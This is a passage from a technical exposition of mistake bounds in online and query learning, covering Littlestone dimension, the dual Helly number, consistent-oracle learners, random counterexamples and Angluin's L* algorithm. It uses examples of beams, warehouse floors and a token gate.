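|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| One band | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 19 | 27 | 39 | 55 |

The obvious learner predicts "safe" until it sees a dangerous speed, then runs a binary search for each end of the band. This is not always optimal. With seven speeds, the adversary can force the first mistake by starting at speed 4 and declaring it dangerous. The lower end of the band may then be any of speeds 1 to 4 and the upper end any of speeds 4 to 7, so the adversary can force two more mistakes in each search, for a total of five. The optimal learner makes at most four. It predicts "dangerous" at speed 4 even before it has seen a dangerous speed. If that prediction is right, it makes at most four mistakes in the two searches. If it is wrong, the band, if there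 is one, must lie within speeds 1 to 3 or 5 to 7, and the adversary can force only three more mistakes.

In the worst case, the obvious learner makes one more mistake than optimal at about half of all grid sizes below 100,000, and never more than one. It does better than the worst-case optimal learner on random data. With 4,095 points in random order and a randomly chosen band, it averaged 8.04 mistakes, and the worst-case optimal learner averaged 10.96. So the worst-case optimal learner is worth using only if something like a planner chooses the inputs.

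With several bands, each endpoint behaves like a separate cut-off once the grid is fine enough, so doubling the number of grid points adds $2j$ mistakes for $j$ bands. On 1,000 points, the formulas give 9 mistakes for a single cut-off, 18 for one band and 70 for up to five bands. A simulator with many unknown cut-offs can therefore have a manageable bound at a coarse tolerance, but each halving of the tolerance adds about one mistake per cut-off.

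### Threshold patterns in other classes

Cut-offs are also the general reason why a uniform bound fails. A class contains $k$ thresholds if there are inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and hypotheses $h_1, \dots, h_k$ such that

$$h_i(x_j) = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad i \leq j.$$

The inputs can be loads, photographs, programs or anything else, as long as some ordering of them produces this pattern. A class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains arbitrarily long threshold patterns. *Encoding orders and trees in real-valued functions* (Conant and Terry, 2026) traces this result to Saharon Shelah's 1971 work in mathematical logic. Wilfrid Hodges later gave a direct proof with explicit numbers. Alon and colleagues restated it in terms of learning while studying which classes can be learned without revealing individual records.

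One direction is the binary search again, since $2^t$ thresholds give a shattered tree of depth $t$. The other direction has to find an order inside an arbitrary tree, and it uses a fact about colouring. If every question in a complete tree of depth $2p-1$ is red or blue, then the tree contains a complete tree of depth $p$ whose questions all have one colour. (The smaller tree may skip levels of the larger one.)

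Take a deep shattered tree and any hypothesis $h_1$ from the class. The tree contains a smaller shattered tree, about half as deep, in which $h_1$ gives the same answer, say 1, to every question. Let $x_1$ be the top question of the smaller tree, and move to the branch where the answer to $x_1$ is 0. Every hypothesis that fits this branch disagrees with $h_1$ on $x_1$, while $h_1$ answers 1 to all the questions that remain. Now choose $h_2$ from those hypotheses and repeat the argument on the rest of the smaller tree. Each step uses up about half the remaining depth, so a tree of depth $2^t - 1$ allows $t$ steps. At least half of the steps share the same repeated answer, 0 or 1, and those steps form a threshold pattern, after possibly reversing the order and dropping one step at the end.

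More careful versions of this argument get longer patterns. With Hodges's bound, a tree of depth 2,046 guarantees ten thresholds, and the version by Alon and colleagues needs only 1,024. Under either bound, *every* class without a uniform bound contains arbitrarily long copies of the beam problem. Any simulator in which an outcome flips at an unknown real number, such as the slope at which a block begins to slide, has the same difficulty unless a grid or tolerance removes it. Whole-number limits also have infinite dimension, but each target has its own finite bound, so infinite dimension alone does not make the counterexamples endless.

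The pattern keeps its form if inputs and hypotheses swap roles. Instead of testing an unknown beam with known loads, one could test an unknown load on beams of known strength. A class therefore has a finite dimension exactly when its swapped version does. The two dimensions can be far apart: the class of all yes-or-no functions on $2^d$ inputs has dimension $2^d$, while the swapped class has dimension $d$. Hatami and Lalov (2026) proved in *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* that the gap is at most exponential, improving on an earlier doubly exponential bound. ChatGPT produced the proof of the final bound after Yuval Filmus gave it a first version of the paper with a weaker result.

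### The price of optimal play

The Standard Optimal Algorithm has to compute two Littlestone dimensions for every prediction. For the beam this means counting limits, but for an arbitrary class it is very hard. Suppose the class is given as a table with $n$ entries, one for each hypothesis's answer to each input. In *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved that even computing the dimension to within a small percentage takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, assuming that randomised algorithms need exponential time for a standard logic problem. Attias and colleagues report that the hardness now extends to approximation within any constant factor.

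A simulator usually comes as a program with adjustable settings, and the full table would be far too large to write out. Schaefer showed that computing the dimension is PSPACE-complete for classes described this compactly, a result Manurangsi (2022) cites in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Hasrati and Ben-David found infinite classes of programs for which no algorithm can carry out the optimal strategy, even though the dimension is finite, as Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2024) recount in *Simple Online Learning with Consistent Oracle*.

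Finding some hypothesis that fits the data is often much easier. For those classes of programs, the learner can run through the list until one program reproduces every recorded answer. In *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023) therefore asked how well a learner can do if its only access to the class is a consistent oracle, a procedure that takes the learner's data and returns one hypothesis that fits. They found a learner that makes at most $C^d$ mistakes on any class of Littlestone dimension $d$, for some constant $C$. Kozachinskiy and Steifer estimate $C$ at $e^{200{,}000}$. Their own, simpler learner makes on the order of $256^d$ mistakes.

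That learner takes a vote among models that the oracle returned after earlier mistakes. When the vote is wrong, the learner keeps half of the voters, all of which gave the wrong answer, and drops the rest. Every model the oracle returns afterward must be right on that input, so it disagrees there with all the models kept. The kept models and the new ones can therefore be placed on opposite sides of a question in a mistake tree. As mistakes accumulate, the learner's models shatter deeper trees. These models all belong to the class, so the depth cannot exceed $d$, and the mistakes must eventually stop.

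Voting makes a large difference even at dimension 1. In the room with a million doors, plain refitting may make 999,999 mistakes, but with voting, the proof by Kozachinskiy and Steifer gives a bound of 271, however many doors there are. Lowering the bound to one requires knowing the whole class.

With only a consistent oracle, the worst-case number of mistakes must grow exponentially with the dimension $d$. An adversary that also controls which fitting model the oracle returns can force $2^{d+1}-1$ mistakes. It asks about that many different inputs, calls every prediction wrong, and has the oracle return any function that fits the answers so far. The oracle has then returned at most $2^{d+1}-1$ functions, too few to shatter a tree of depth $d+1$, so they could all have come from a class of dimension $d$. Kozachinskiy and Steifer raised this lower bound to $3^d$ and left open the best base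 for the exponential, which lies between 3 and 256. At dimension 10, the optimal learner makes 10 mistakes, while the adversary can force at least 59,049 on any deterministic learner with only a consistent oracle. The known upper bound is around $10^{24}$.

These are worst cases for both the oracle and the inputs. An ordinary fitting procedure doesn't select models adversarially, and Assos and colleagues expect their method to stop far sooner in practice. They argue that theorists should start from operations people can run, then work out what guarantees are possible. That seems the right starting point for simulators, because people refit them routinely and nobody computes a Littlestone dimension.

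A stronger fitting procedure doesn't remove the exponential number of mistakes. Attias and colleagues let the learner toss coins and submit any finite set of inputs with any answers, including inputs the adversary has not used. The procedure returns the hypothesis with the fewest errors on that set. The learner still makes on the order of $2^d$ mistakes on average in the worst case. The proof uses a threshold class with $2^d$ points in an order the learner doesn't know. The points lie in nested regions at random positions in a high-dimensional cube, so a finite number of queries almost surely misses the regions from which later inputs will come. The learner therefore has no information about the next answer and is wrong half the time.

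A learner that has the list of inputs in advance can avoid this. Attias and colleagues showed that it can recover every possible pattern of answers by repeatedly asking whether any hypothesis fits a given set of labels. For $T$ inputs and VC dimension $v$, this takes on the order of $T^{v+1}$ questions, after which the learner can play optimally. But if there are at least 100 inputs and the learner asks at most $T/20$ questions, the adversary can force $T/20$ mistakes on average. *An Exponential Deterministic--Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026) applies this to a single cut-off on points in an unknown order. Any pattern of answers is then possible, since the order may put all the positive points before all the negative ones. With 1,000 inputs known in advance and 50 questions, the adversary can force at least 50 mistakes on average, compared with nine for a learner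 that knows the order.

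## One flaw in an unknown place: what the learner is allowed to submit

Suppose a warehouse floor has $n$ cells, and a robot's wheels grip on every cell except one. Each hypothesis names one cell as slippery, so the class has $n$ members, but its Littlestone dimension is only 1. A "yes" to "Is this cell slippery?" identifies the target and leaves nothing to ask, so no complete tree of questions can be deeper than one level. The room with one unlocked door has the same structure. Refitting failed up to $N-1$ times there, while the majority vote failed at most once. This difference is due entirely to which models the learner may submit.

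With 1,000 cells, the adversary can therefore force 999 counterexamples on a proper learner by saying that each cell the learner names is normal. An improper learner needs only one correction, because it can submit a model it knows is false: a floor with no slippery cell.

Maass and Turan (1992), in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models*, point out that making this class larger can make it far easier to learn. If the floor might have no slippery cell, there are 1,001 hypotheses instead of 1,000, but a proper learner may now submit the flawless floor, and its worst case drops from 999 counterexamples to one. Thresholds on a grid don't behave this way, because a proper learner already does as well there as an improper one. Maass and Turan also observe that every known proof of a gap between proper and improper learners, for a specific class, worked by finding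 a copy of the single-flaw class inside it.

A proper learner can even need fewer counterexamples than the majority vote. In another of their examples, translated to the warehouse, a slippery cell also lights a lamp for its zone. About half the cells are in zone 1, a quarter in zone 2, and so on. The class also includes floors where one lamp is lit without a slippery cell, and a floor with nothing wrong. The learner first submits "nothing wrong". If the counterexample is a cell, that cell identifies the target. If it is a lamp, the learner submits "only this lamp is lit", and any further counterexample must be the slippery cell, so the learner sees at most two counterexamples. The majority vote instead predicts that lamp 1 is lit, then lamp 2, then lamp 3, and the adversary can refute it at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ times when $n$ is large.

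### The dual Helly number

A list that labels all 1,000 cells normal fits no proper model, but any 999 of its labels fit the model that puts the flaw in the remaining cell. The adversary's strategy depends on this list because every proper model contradicts it somewhere, but the learner can't detect that the list is false until it has all 1,000 labels.

The dual Helly number $K$, formerly called the strong consistency dimension, measures how large such a hidden contradiction can be. Let $H$ be the set of possible targets and $P$ the set of models the learner may submit. Then $K$ is the least $k \geq 2$ such that every list of labels that no model in $P$ fits has a subset of at most $k$ labels that no target in $H$ fits. If there is no such $k$, $K$ is infinite. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) uses this number to study proper learning from random data.

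For the single-flaw class with only proper models, a list of labels can go wrong in three ways:

- It calls the same cell both normal and slippery.
- It calls two different cells slippery.
- It calls all $n$ cells normal.

If a list labels one cell both normal and slippery, or labels two cells slippery, two of its labels are enough to show that no permitted model fits it. If a list labels every cell normal, all $n$ labels are needed, so $K = n$, which is 1,000 here. If $P$ also includes the floor with no slippery cells, the all-normal list fits a permitted model and no longer counts, so $K = 2$.

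$K$ is small for cut-offs. For the beam on a grid of loads, every contradiction includes two labels that conflict on their own, such as a load that fails and a heavier one that holds. Contradicting a single dangerous band of speeds takes three labels (dangerous, safe, dangerous), and contradicting up to $j$ bands takes $2j+1$.

The general lower bound is $K-1$ counterexamples, and Hanneke and colleagues trace the argument to Angluin. If $K$ is more than 2, $K-1$ labels are not always enough to expose a contradiction, so there is a list $S$ that no permitted model fits, although any $K-1$ of its labels fit some target. Every model the learner submits disagrees with $S$ on some input, and the adversary returns such an input with its label from $S$. After $K-1$ counterexamples, some target still agrees with all of them, so every counterexample was valid.

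On a floor with infinitely many cells, any finite set of "normal" labels fits some target, so $K$ is infinite and no single bound holds for a proper learner on every target. But the learner can have a bound that depends on the target. If it names the cells in order and the flaw is in cell $t$, it receives at most $t-1$ counterexamples.

### From two numbers to an upper bound

So a proper learner faces only two obstacles, the Littlestone dimension $L$ and the dual Helly number $K$. Balcázar and colleagues proved the first case, a finite list of $N$ candidates, in a 2002 paper, and *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) retells their proof.

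The learner looks for labels that are nearly unanimous, meaning that fewer than $1/K$ of the surviving candidates disagree with them. For any $K$ of these labels, the candidates that disagree with at least one make up less than the whole list, so some candidate fits all $K$. By the definition of $K$, some permitted model then fits *every* nearly unanimous label, and the learner submits that model. If a counterexample comes back, the correct label there was not nearly unanimous, so at least $1/K$ of the candidates were wrong about it and drop out. The learner therefore receives at most $K \ln N$ counterexamples. With a million candidates and $K = 3$, that is 41, compared with 19 for an unrestricted majority vote.

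The bound gives no finite limit for an infinite class, so Chase and Freitag replaced the count of candidates with the Littlestone dimension $L$. They proved that a learner restricted to $P$ has a uniform bound on its queries exactly when $L$ and $K$ are both finite, and that $K^L$ queries are then enough.

The proof lowers the dimension step by step. Any input splits the targets into those that label it 0 and those that label it 1, and at most one of the two groups keeps the full dimension. Suppose that on every input one group does, and let $B$ be the function that gives each input that group's label. If $B$ is a permitted model, the learner submits it, and any counterexample lowers the dimension. If $B$ is not permitted, then there are $K$ inputs such that every target disagrees with $B$ on at least one of them, which sorts the targets into $K$ subclasses of lower dimension. The learner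 assumes that the target is in one subclass, uses as many queries as that subclass can need, and moves on to the next if it hasn't succeeded. If some input splits the targets into two groups that both have lower dimension, the learner does the same with those two. Each step down in dimension multiplies the number of queries by at most $K$.

Chase and Freitag showed that when $K = 2$, the restriction does not increase the number of counterexamples the learner needs, which is still at most $L$. This is why binary search could stay within the class of thresholds.

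Their general proof uses only contradictions in complete descriptions of the system, which can be much easier to expose than contradictions in a partial list. In one of their examples, the 1,000 cells are divided into ten halls of ten aisles, with ten cells in each aisle, and a slippery cell also sets off an alarm for its aisle and its hall. The Littlestone dimension is 3. Any false description that covers every hall, aisle and cell contains a contradiction of at most 11 labels, such as an alarm in one hall and none in its ten aisles. But the adversary can call each named cell normal without mentioning the alarms, which again forces 999 counterexamples. The dual Helly number accounts for such partial lists, so it is 1,000 here and correctly predicts the difficulty.

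Hanneke and colleagues improved $K^L$ to

$$4LK\ln(2K).$$

With $L = 10$ and $K = 5$, the bound drops from 9,765,625 to 460. The lower bound is the larger of $L$ and $K-1$, which is 10 here. Some classes need on the order of $LK$ counterexamples and others need only about as many as the lower bound, so $L$ and $K$ alone don't determine the exact count.

The improvement comes from working on all the subclasses at once instead of exhausting one before trying the next. The learner keeps a weighted committee. Each member has its own version space and predicts with the Standard Optimal Algorithm. At each step, the learner lists the predictions backed by all but $1/(2K)$ of the total weight.

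- If a permitted model matches the whole list, the learner submits it. A counterexample then shows that at least $1/(2K)$ of the weight was on the wrong answer, and the learner multiplies the weight of those members by $1/(2K)$.
- If no permitted model matches, some $K$ predictions on the list contradict every target, so at least one of them is false. The learner replaces each member with $K$ copies, each assuming that a different one of these predictions is false. A copy takes the same cut in weight if the original member had made the prediction it now rejects.

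In both cases the total weight is multiplied by at most $1 - 1/(4K)$. In one line of copies, every assumption is true. That line errs at most $L$ times, so its weight, and therefore the total, never falls below $(1/2K)^L$. Comparing this lower limit with the rate at which the total shrinks gives the bound.

### Permitting a few more models

If $K$ is large or infinite, the remedy is to let the learner submit functions outside the class. Chase and Freitag allow every function whose labels on any $L+1$ points match some possible target. On the warehouse floor, $L+1$ is 2. Any two "normal" labels match some target, so this rule adds the flawless floor. It adds nothing else, because no target has two slippery cells. In general, the enlarged set has the same Littlestone dimension as the original class, and the learner needs at most $(L+1)^L$ queries.

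Another way is to let a few models vote. Take three proper models that each mark a different cell as slippery. Every cell then gets at most one vote for "slippery", so the majority vote labels the whole floor normal, which is the model a proper learner cannot submit.

Hanneke and colleagues proved a similar result for every class with a finite Littlestone dimension $L$. A learner that submits only majority votes of $p$ hypotheses makes at most a constant times $L$ mistakes. The number of voters $p$ is proportional to the VC dimension of the swapped class, in which inputs and hypotheses exchange roles, and doesn't grow with the number of candidates. For the single-flaw class that dimension is 1, so the planner can run a committee of simulators of fixed size instead of running every surviving candidate, perhaps a million of them, as halving would require. The committee also keeps the submitted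 models fairly simple. Hanneke and colleagues note that nobody knew whether the functions submitted by the Standard Optimal Algorithm have even a bounded VC dimension. However, a small committee's majority vote can still produce a model that matches no single candidate, as happened with three voters in the cyclic rankings.

### Less hostile counterexamples

A proper learner does badly on the warehouse floor because the adversary always picks the least useful counterexample. If the learner names cell 1 and the flaw is in cell 7, the model and the target differ on both cells, and the adversary returns cell 1. If a fair coin chose between the two cells instead, each wrong guess would have an even chance of revealing the flaw, and the learner would need about two counterexamples on average rather than as many as 999.

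Angluin and Dohrn showed in 2017 that, with such random counterexamples, a proper learner can identify one of $N$ candidates in at most $\log_2 N$ queries on average. Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023), in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*, replaced the logarithm with $2L$ for finite classes. For a million cells, this lowers the bound from about 20 queries to 2.

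Braverman and colleagues found a short proof that uses a simple rule for the learner. Suppose the counterexample is a random input on which the model and the target disagree. The learner scores each candidate by how often, on a random input, the group of candidates that share its answer keeps the full dimension, and submits the candidate $h$ with the highest score. Where $h$ and the true target $c$ agree, they belong to the same group, so those inputs add equally to both scores. Since $h$ scores at least as high as $c$, its group must keep the full dimension at least as often as $c$'s on the inputs where they differ. At most one of the two groups can keep it on any such input, so $c$'s group does so at most half the time. A counterexample leaves only the candidates in $c$'s group, so it has at least an even chance of lowering the dimension.

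Under this rule, the learner names the warehouse cell that random tests visit least. If that guess is wrong, the flaw is in a cell that the tests visit at least as often, so the counterexample is at least as likely to be the flawed cell as the named one.

Braverman and colleagues extended the result from random counterexamples to those chosen by any *symmetric* rule. A rule is symmetric if swapping the model and the target leaves the choice of counterexample (or its probabilities) unchanged. A test suite that runs in a fixed order and stops at the first failure is symmetric, because the first test on which two simulators disagree is the same whichever one is the target. The adversary that forced 999 counterexamples is not symmetric. It returns cell 1 when the learner names cell 1 and the flaw is in cell 7, but cell 7 when the learner names cell 7 and the flaw is in cell 1. A reward-seeking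 planner is also asymmetric, because it prefers inputs where the model predicts more reward than the planner would actually get.

For a finite class with dimension $L$ and any symmetric rule, a randomised proper learner needs at most $2L+1$ queries on average, including the final correct one. The proof treats each round as a game. The learner picks a model $h$ from the version space, the adversary picks a target $c$ from it, and the adversary's payoff is the probability that the counterexample leaves the dimension unchanged. By symmetry, the counterexample has the same distribution if $h$ and $c$ trade places. And on any input where they differ, their two groups cannot both keep the full dimension. Therefore

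$$\text{payoff}(h, c) + \text{payoff}(c, h) \leq 1.$$

If the adversary draws $c$ from a distribution the learner knows, the learner can draw $h$ from the same distribution, and the inequality then limits the average payoff to one half. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) uses this strategy for a target drawn from a known distribution. The learner draws its first model from that distribution, removes the candidates that the counterexample refutes, and draws again from the rest.

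The learner usually doesn't know the adversary's distribution, but von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it doesn't need to. In a finite game, if the learner can hold the payoff to one half against any one distribution known in advance, then a single mixture of models does so against all of them. Each query therefore lowers the dimension with probability at least one half, so each level takes at most two queries on average. Braverman and colleagues also describe a symmetric rule that forces at least $L/2$ queries on average, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

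The learner has to know the rule that generates the counterexamples to compute its mixture. This assumption is reasonable when the counterexamples come from a fixed test suite, but less so when they come from users who report failures. Braverman and colleagues leave open how much the learner can do if it can only sample from the process that generates the tests.

### Infinitely many cells

The averages above no longer hold on an infinite floor, even though the Littlestone dimension is still 1. Suppose random tests visit cell 1 half the time, cell 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving with each cell. The learner can't name the least-visited cell, because there isn't one. If it names cell 5 and the flaw is in cell 25, the chance that the counterexample reveals the flaw is about one in a million. Whatever cells the learner plans to name in its first hundred rounds, the flaw can be so far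 out that the learner will almost certainly find out only that those cells are normal.

The proof fails at the step that uses the minimax theorem. Suppose a test suite checks the cells in order and returns the first disagreement. If the learner names a cell before the flaw, it learns only that this cell is normal. If it names one beyond the flaw, the first disagreement is the flaw itself. The learner therefore does better when it names a larger number than the adversary's. If it knows the adversary's distribution, it can draw from the same one, as before, and do well at least half the time. It has no good strategy against an unknown distribution, because whatever distribution over the whole numbers it draws from, there is a number that its draws will almost never exceed.

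Hanneke and colleagues proved that this kind of game, called "guess the larger number", is the only obstacle to the minimax theorem for infinite games with yes-or-no payoffs. The theorem holds as long as the payoff table does not contain arbitrarily large triangular patterns, which are the same as the threshold pattern.

The number of counterexamples can still be bounded, but the bound depends on where the flaw is. With the tests in order, the learner can name cells 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it passes the flaw. If the flaw is in cell 1,000,000, the learner receives 21 counterexamples. The cell numbers could increase much faster, but no sequence gives one bound for all positions of the flaw.

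Chase and colleagues restored a finite average by making the target random too. If the class is countable and the learner knows how likely each target is, the learner can start with a finite set that contains the target with high probability. It runs the finite method on that set for a limited number of rounds and moves to a larger set if the method fails. The average number of queries over random targets and counterexamples is then proportional to $L$, up to logarithmic factors.

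### When the reply is only "wrong"

A learner told only that its answer is wrong can infer the right answer if there are two possible answers, but not if there are more. With this feedback, a symmetric rule and $k$ possible answers, Braverman and colleagues proved an upper bound on the order of $L\,k\log k$ queries on average. A learner might be in this position if a robot's log records that a step went wrong but not where the robot ended up.

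In their example of a class that needs this many, the target is a list of $d$ secret numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is prime. An input is another list of $d$ numbers, and the answer is the remainder when the sum of the products of corresponding entries is divided by $p$. The class has Littlestone dimension $d$ and $k = p$ possible answers.

With three secret numbers and $p = 101$, there are about a million candidates. If each counterexample comes with the correct answer, it supplies a new linear equation, and a consistent learner can solve for the secret after three. If the reply is only "wrong", the learner can rule out just the candidates that give the answer it submitted, typically about 1% of them, so it needs about 1,400 counterexamples to reduce a million candidates to one. The counterexamples in this example are random, so the increase comes from the missing answers and not from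 a hostile choice of inputs. Braverman and colleagues measured how much information each reply can carry and proved that no learner does better by more than a constant factor.

For the upper bound, the learner considers every way of filling in the missing answers. It gives each version a weight, and each version predicts with the Standard Optimal Algorithm as if its answers were correct. When the learner is told "wrong", it lowers the weight of the versions that predicted the refuted answer and raises the weight of the others, with the largest relative increase for those that had little weight. In each round, the version with the true answers tends either to gain weight or to lose a dimension. It can lose a dimension only $L$ times, and it can gain weight only on the order of $k \log k$ times for each loss.

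It is an open question whether this factor is necessary for every class. The bound of order $L$ with correct answers is tight for every finite class, but Braverman and colleagues proved the $k \log k$ lower bound only for particular classes.

### Drawing the model at random

A proper learner can also protect itself by keeping its choice of model secret until the input arrives. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, studied a game of $T$ rounds in which the learner chooses a probability distribution over the class, the adversary presents a labelled input, and the learner's loss is the probability that a randomly drawn model gets that input wrong. They proved in September 2026 that the total expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of

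$$L \log T.$$

The best earlier bound, by Daskalakis and Golowich, had $\log^6 T$ in place of $\log T$.

On the floor with 1,000 cells, the learner can name a cell at random from those it hasn't yet ruled out. The adversary's best plan is to present normal cells one after another. The first has a chance of 1 in 1,000 of being the cell the learner named, the next 1 in 999, and so on. The sum

$$\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{999} + \dots + \frac{1}{2}$$

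is about 6.5, and the expected number of mistakes never exceeds that, however long the game runs.

The factor of $\log T$ appears when the size of the floor grows with the length of the game. For a million rounds, the difficult size is about 72,000 cells. If the adversary presents only normal cells, a learner that keeps choosing uniformly from all the cells makes about 14 mistakes on average, and one that drops the cells it has ruled out makes about 11. Chase and Mehalel proved that no other strategy avoids the logarithmic factor, and built classes of every dimension for which the bound is tight. For some classes, proper learning from random data also adds a factor of $\log T$.

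Their learner tries to imitate the Standard Optimal Algorithm with a random mixture of proper models. If some mixture disagrees with the algorithm with probability at most $2/T$ on every input, the learner uses it. Otherwise, they show that there is a set of $T^3$ inputs such that every candidate disagrees with the algorithm on at least one of them. Sorting the candidates by where they disagree gives $T^3$ subclasses of lower dimension, much as in Chase and Freitag's proof. The learner never has to split more than $L$ times in a row, so it needs at most $T^{3L}$ experts, one for each sequence of subclasses. A standard weighting method follows the best expert, with extra mistakes proportional to the logarithm of the number of experts, which is at most $3L \log T$.

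An infinite floor is easy for the learner in this setting, although symmetric counterexamples defeated it there. For a game of 1,000 rounds, the learner can name one of the first million cells at random. Each normal cell the adversary presents then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being the named cell. The learner therefore makes at most 1.001 mistakes on average, with up to 1 on the flaw and up to 0.001 on the normal cells.

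This works only because the adversary can't see which cell the learner drew, whereas in Angluin's game it can. If the learner names cells at random in that game, the adversary still answers each wrong guess with "that cell is normal", and on a floor of 1,000 cells the learner needs 499.5 counterexamples on average, which is still half the worst case. A planner is like Angluin's adversary because it searches the simulator that the learner actually drew.

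## Finite-state machines: counterexamples combined with chosen experiments

A robot stands at a token-operated gate. The action *grab* takes the token off its hook, or puts it back if the robot is holding it. When the gate is closed, the action *push* does nothing unless the robot has the token. If it does, the token drops into a slot and the gate opens. Pushing the open gate closes it, and the token doesn't come back. The robot sees only whether the gate is open.

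| State | After grab | After push | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: token on the hook | B | A | closed |
| B: token in hand | A | C | closed |
| C: gate open | C | D | open |
| D: token gone | D | D | closed |

This is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states in which an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. The hypothesis class is the set of all automata with at most $n$ states. Since the learner can't see the state, an input is now a sequence of actions from the start, and the answer is whether the gate is open at the end.

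For the earlier classes, the learner relied on counterexamples. Here it can also run experiments, called membership queries, in which it picks a sequence of actions, runs it from the start and looks at the gate. Each experiment starts afresh, with a token back on the hook. Angluin's algorithm $L^*$ (1987) combines these experiments with counterexamples. It identifies any $n$-state automaton after at most $n-1$ counterexamples, without knowing $n$ beforehand.

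### The observation table

$L^*$ records its observations in a table. Each row stands for a sequence of actions, and each column for a test to run after it. The entry is 1 if the gate is open after the row's actions followed by the column's, and 0 if it is closed. The upper rows are the sequences the learner uses to build its states. The lower rows are all other sequences formed by adding one action to an upper row.

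The learner fills in the table by experiment and then checks two conditions:

- The table is *closed* if the pattern of 0s and 1s in every lower row also occurs in some upper row. If a lower row has a new pattern, the learner moves it to the upper part and adds its extensions below.
- The table is *consistent* if any two upper rows with the same pattern still match after both are extended by the same action. If they differ after some action $a$ in some column $e$, the learner adds the test "$a$, then $e$" as a new column.

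Once both conditions hold, the learner can build a model. Each distinct pattern in the upper rows becomes a state, and the pattern in the empty sequence's row is the starting state. To find where action $a$ leads from a state, the learner takes an upper row with that state's pattern, adds $a$ to the end of the row's sequence and looks up the pattern for the longer sequence. Closedness ensures that this pattern is one of the states, and consistency ensures that the result doesn't depend on which row the learner took.

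The method relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) restates. Two sequences are equivalent if every continuation gives the same answer after both. The smallest automaton for a given behaviour has exactly one state for each group of equivalent sequences. The table approximates these groups using the few continuations the learner has tried so far.

### Learning the gate

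Here g means grab, p means push and ε means the empty sequence. The first table has the single column ε, meaning no further action. The gate is closed after ε, g and p, so the first model has one state, and in that model the gate never opens.

Suppose a planner whose job is to keep the gate shut runs into the counterexample gp, after which the gate is open. Angluin's rule is to add the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper rows, so the learner adds g and gp. The rows ε and g both contain 0, but a push leaves the gate closed after ε and opens it after g. The table is therefore inconsistent, so the learner adds p as a column.

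There are now three patterns, and the second model has three states. It is wrong about what happens after gpp, when the robot has opened the gate and closed it again. The gate is then closed and a push doesn't open it, just as at the start, so the model treats the two situations as the same state and predicts a token on the hook.

A planner asked to open the gate twice will exploit this with the plan gppgp. In reality the gate stays shut. When the learner adds this sequence and its prefixes, ε and gpp have the same pattern, but after a further grab they differ in column p. The new column is gp, and it separates the fourth state from the first:

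| Actions so far | ε | p | gp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gp | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gpp | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model built from these four patterns is correct. The learner has used two counterexamples and 25 experiments.

### Why every counterexample reveals a state

Two sequences that lead to the same real state give the same results on every test, so the table never has more than $n$ different patterns. The remaining step is to show that each counterexample adds at least one new pattern.

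Let one upper row represent each state of the model, with ε representing the starting state. Let the counterexample be $w = a_1 a_2 \dots a_m$, and let $u_i$ be the row that represents the model's state after the first $i$ actions. Let $r_i$ be the real result of running $u_i$ followed by the remaining actions $a_{i+1} \dots a_m$. Then $r_0$ is the true answer for $w$, because $u_0$ is empty, and $r_m$ is the recorded result of $u_m$ alone, which is what the model predicts for $w$. Since $w$ is a counterexample, $r_0 \neq r_m$, so $r_i \neq r_{i+1}$ for some $i$.

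At that step, let $v$ be the actions after $a_{i+1}$. Running $v$ after $u_i a_{i+1}$ and after $u_{i+1}$ gives different results, but the model treats the two as the same state because their rows had the same pattern. If the learner adds $v$ as a column, the row for $u_i a_{i+1}$ no longer matches the row for $u_{i+1}$. It already differed from the rows of all the other representatives, so it now has a new pattern. The first model has at least one state and no model has more than $n$, so there can be at most $n-1$ counterexamples.

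For gppgp, the results $r_0$ to $r_5$ are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The result changes between $r_2$ and $r_3$, where the remaining actions are gp. This is the column that exposed the missing token.

Angluin's rule of adding prefixes also produces a new pattern. If it didn't, consistency would force every prefix, up to and including the whole counterexample, to have the same pattern as the state the old model assigned to it. The old model's answer on the counterexample would then be correct, but it is known to be wrong.

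### The number of experiments

Let $k$ be the number of actions and $m$ the length of the longest counterexample. The table in $L^*$ has at most $n$ columns, but each counterexample can add $m$ upper rows. The number of experiments is therefore at most

$$n\bigl(1 + k(n + m(n-1))\bigr),$$

which for fixed $k$ grows like $mn^2$, the figure that Chase and Freitag give. With ten states, two actions and counterexamples of 100 steps, that is 18,210 experiments.

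Most of those rows are unnecessary. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, improved the algorithm by adding only the column $v$ from the proof above. As Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, explain, the learner can find it by binary search. It knows that $r_0$ and $r_m$ differ, so it tests the middle result, keeps a half whose two ends differ, and repeats. The upper part of the table then needs only one row per state, and the total is at most

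$$n(1 + kn) + (n-1)\lceil \log_2 m \rceil.$$

The same example now takes 273 experiments instead of 18,210, and the gate takes 17 instead of 25. The saving matters when a planner supplies the counterexamples, because a plan may run for thousands of steps before it fails. Isberner and Steffen add that the search is tricky to implement and that people have sometimes disputed its correctness. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes an implementation of $L^*$ itself that is verified in the proof assistant Lean.

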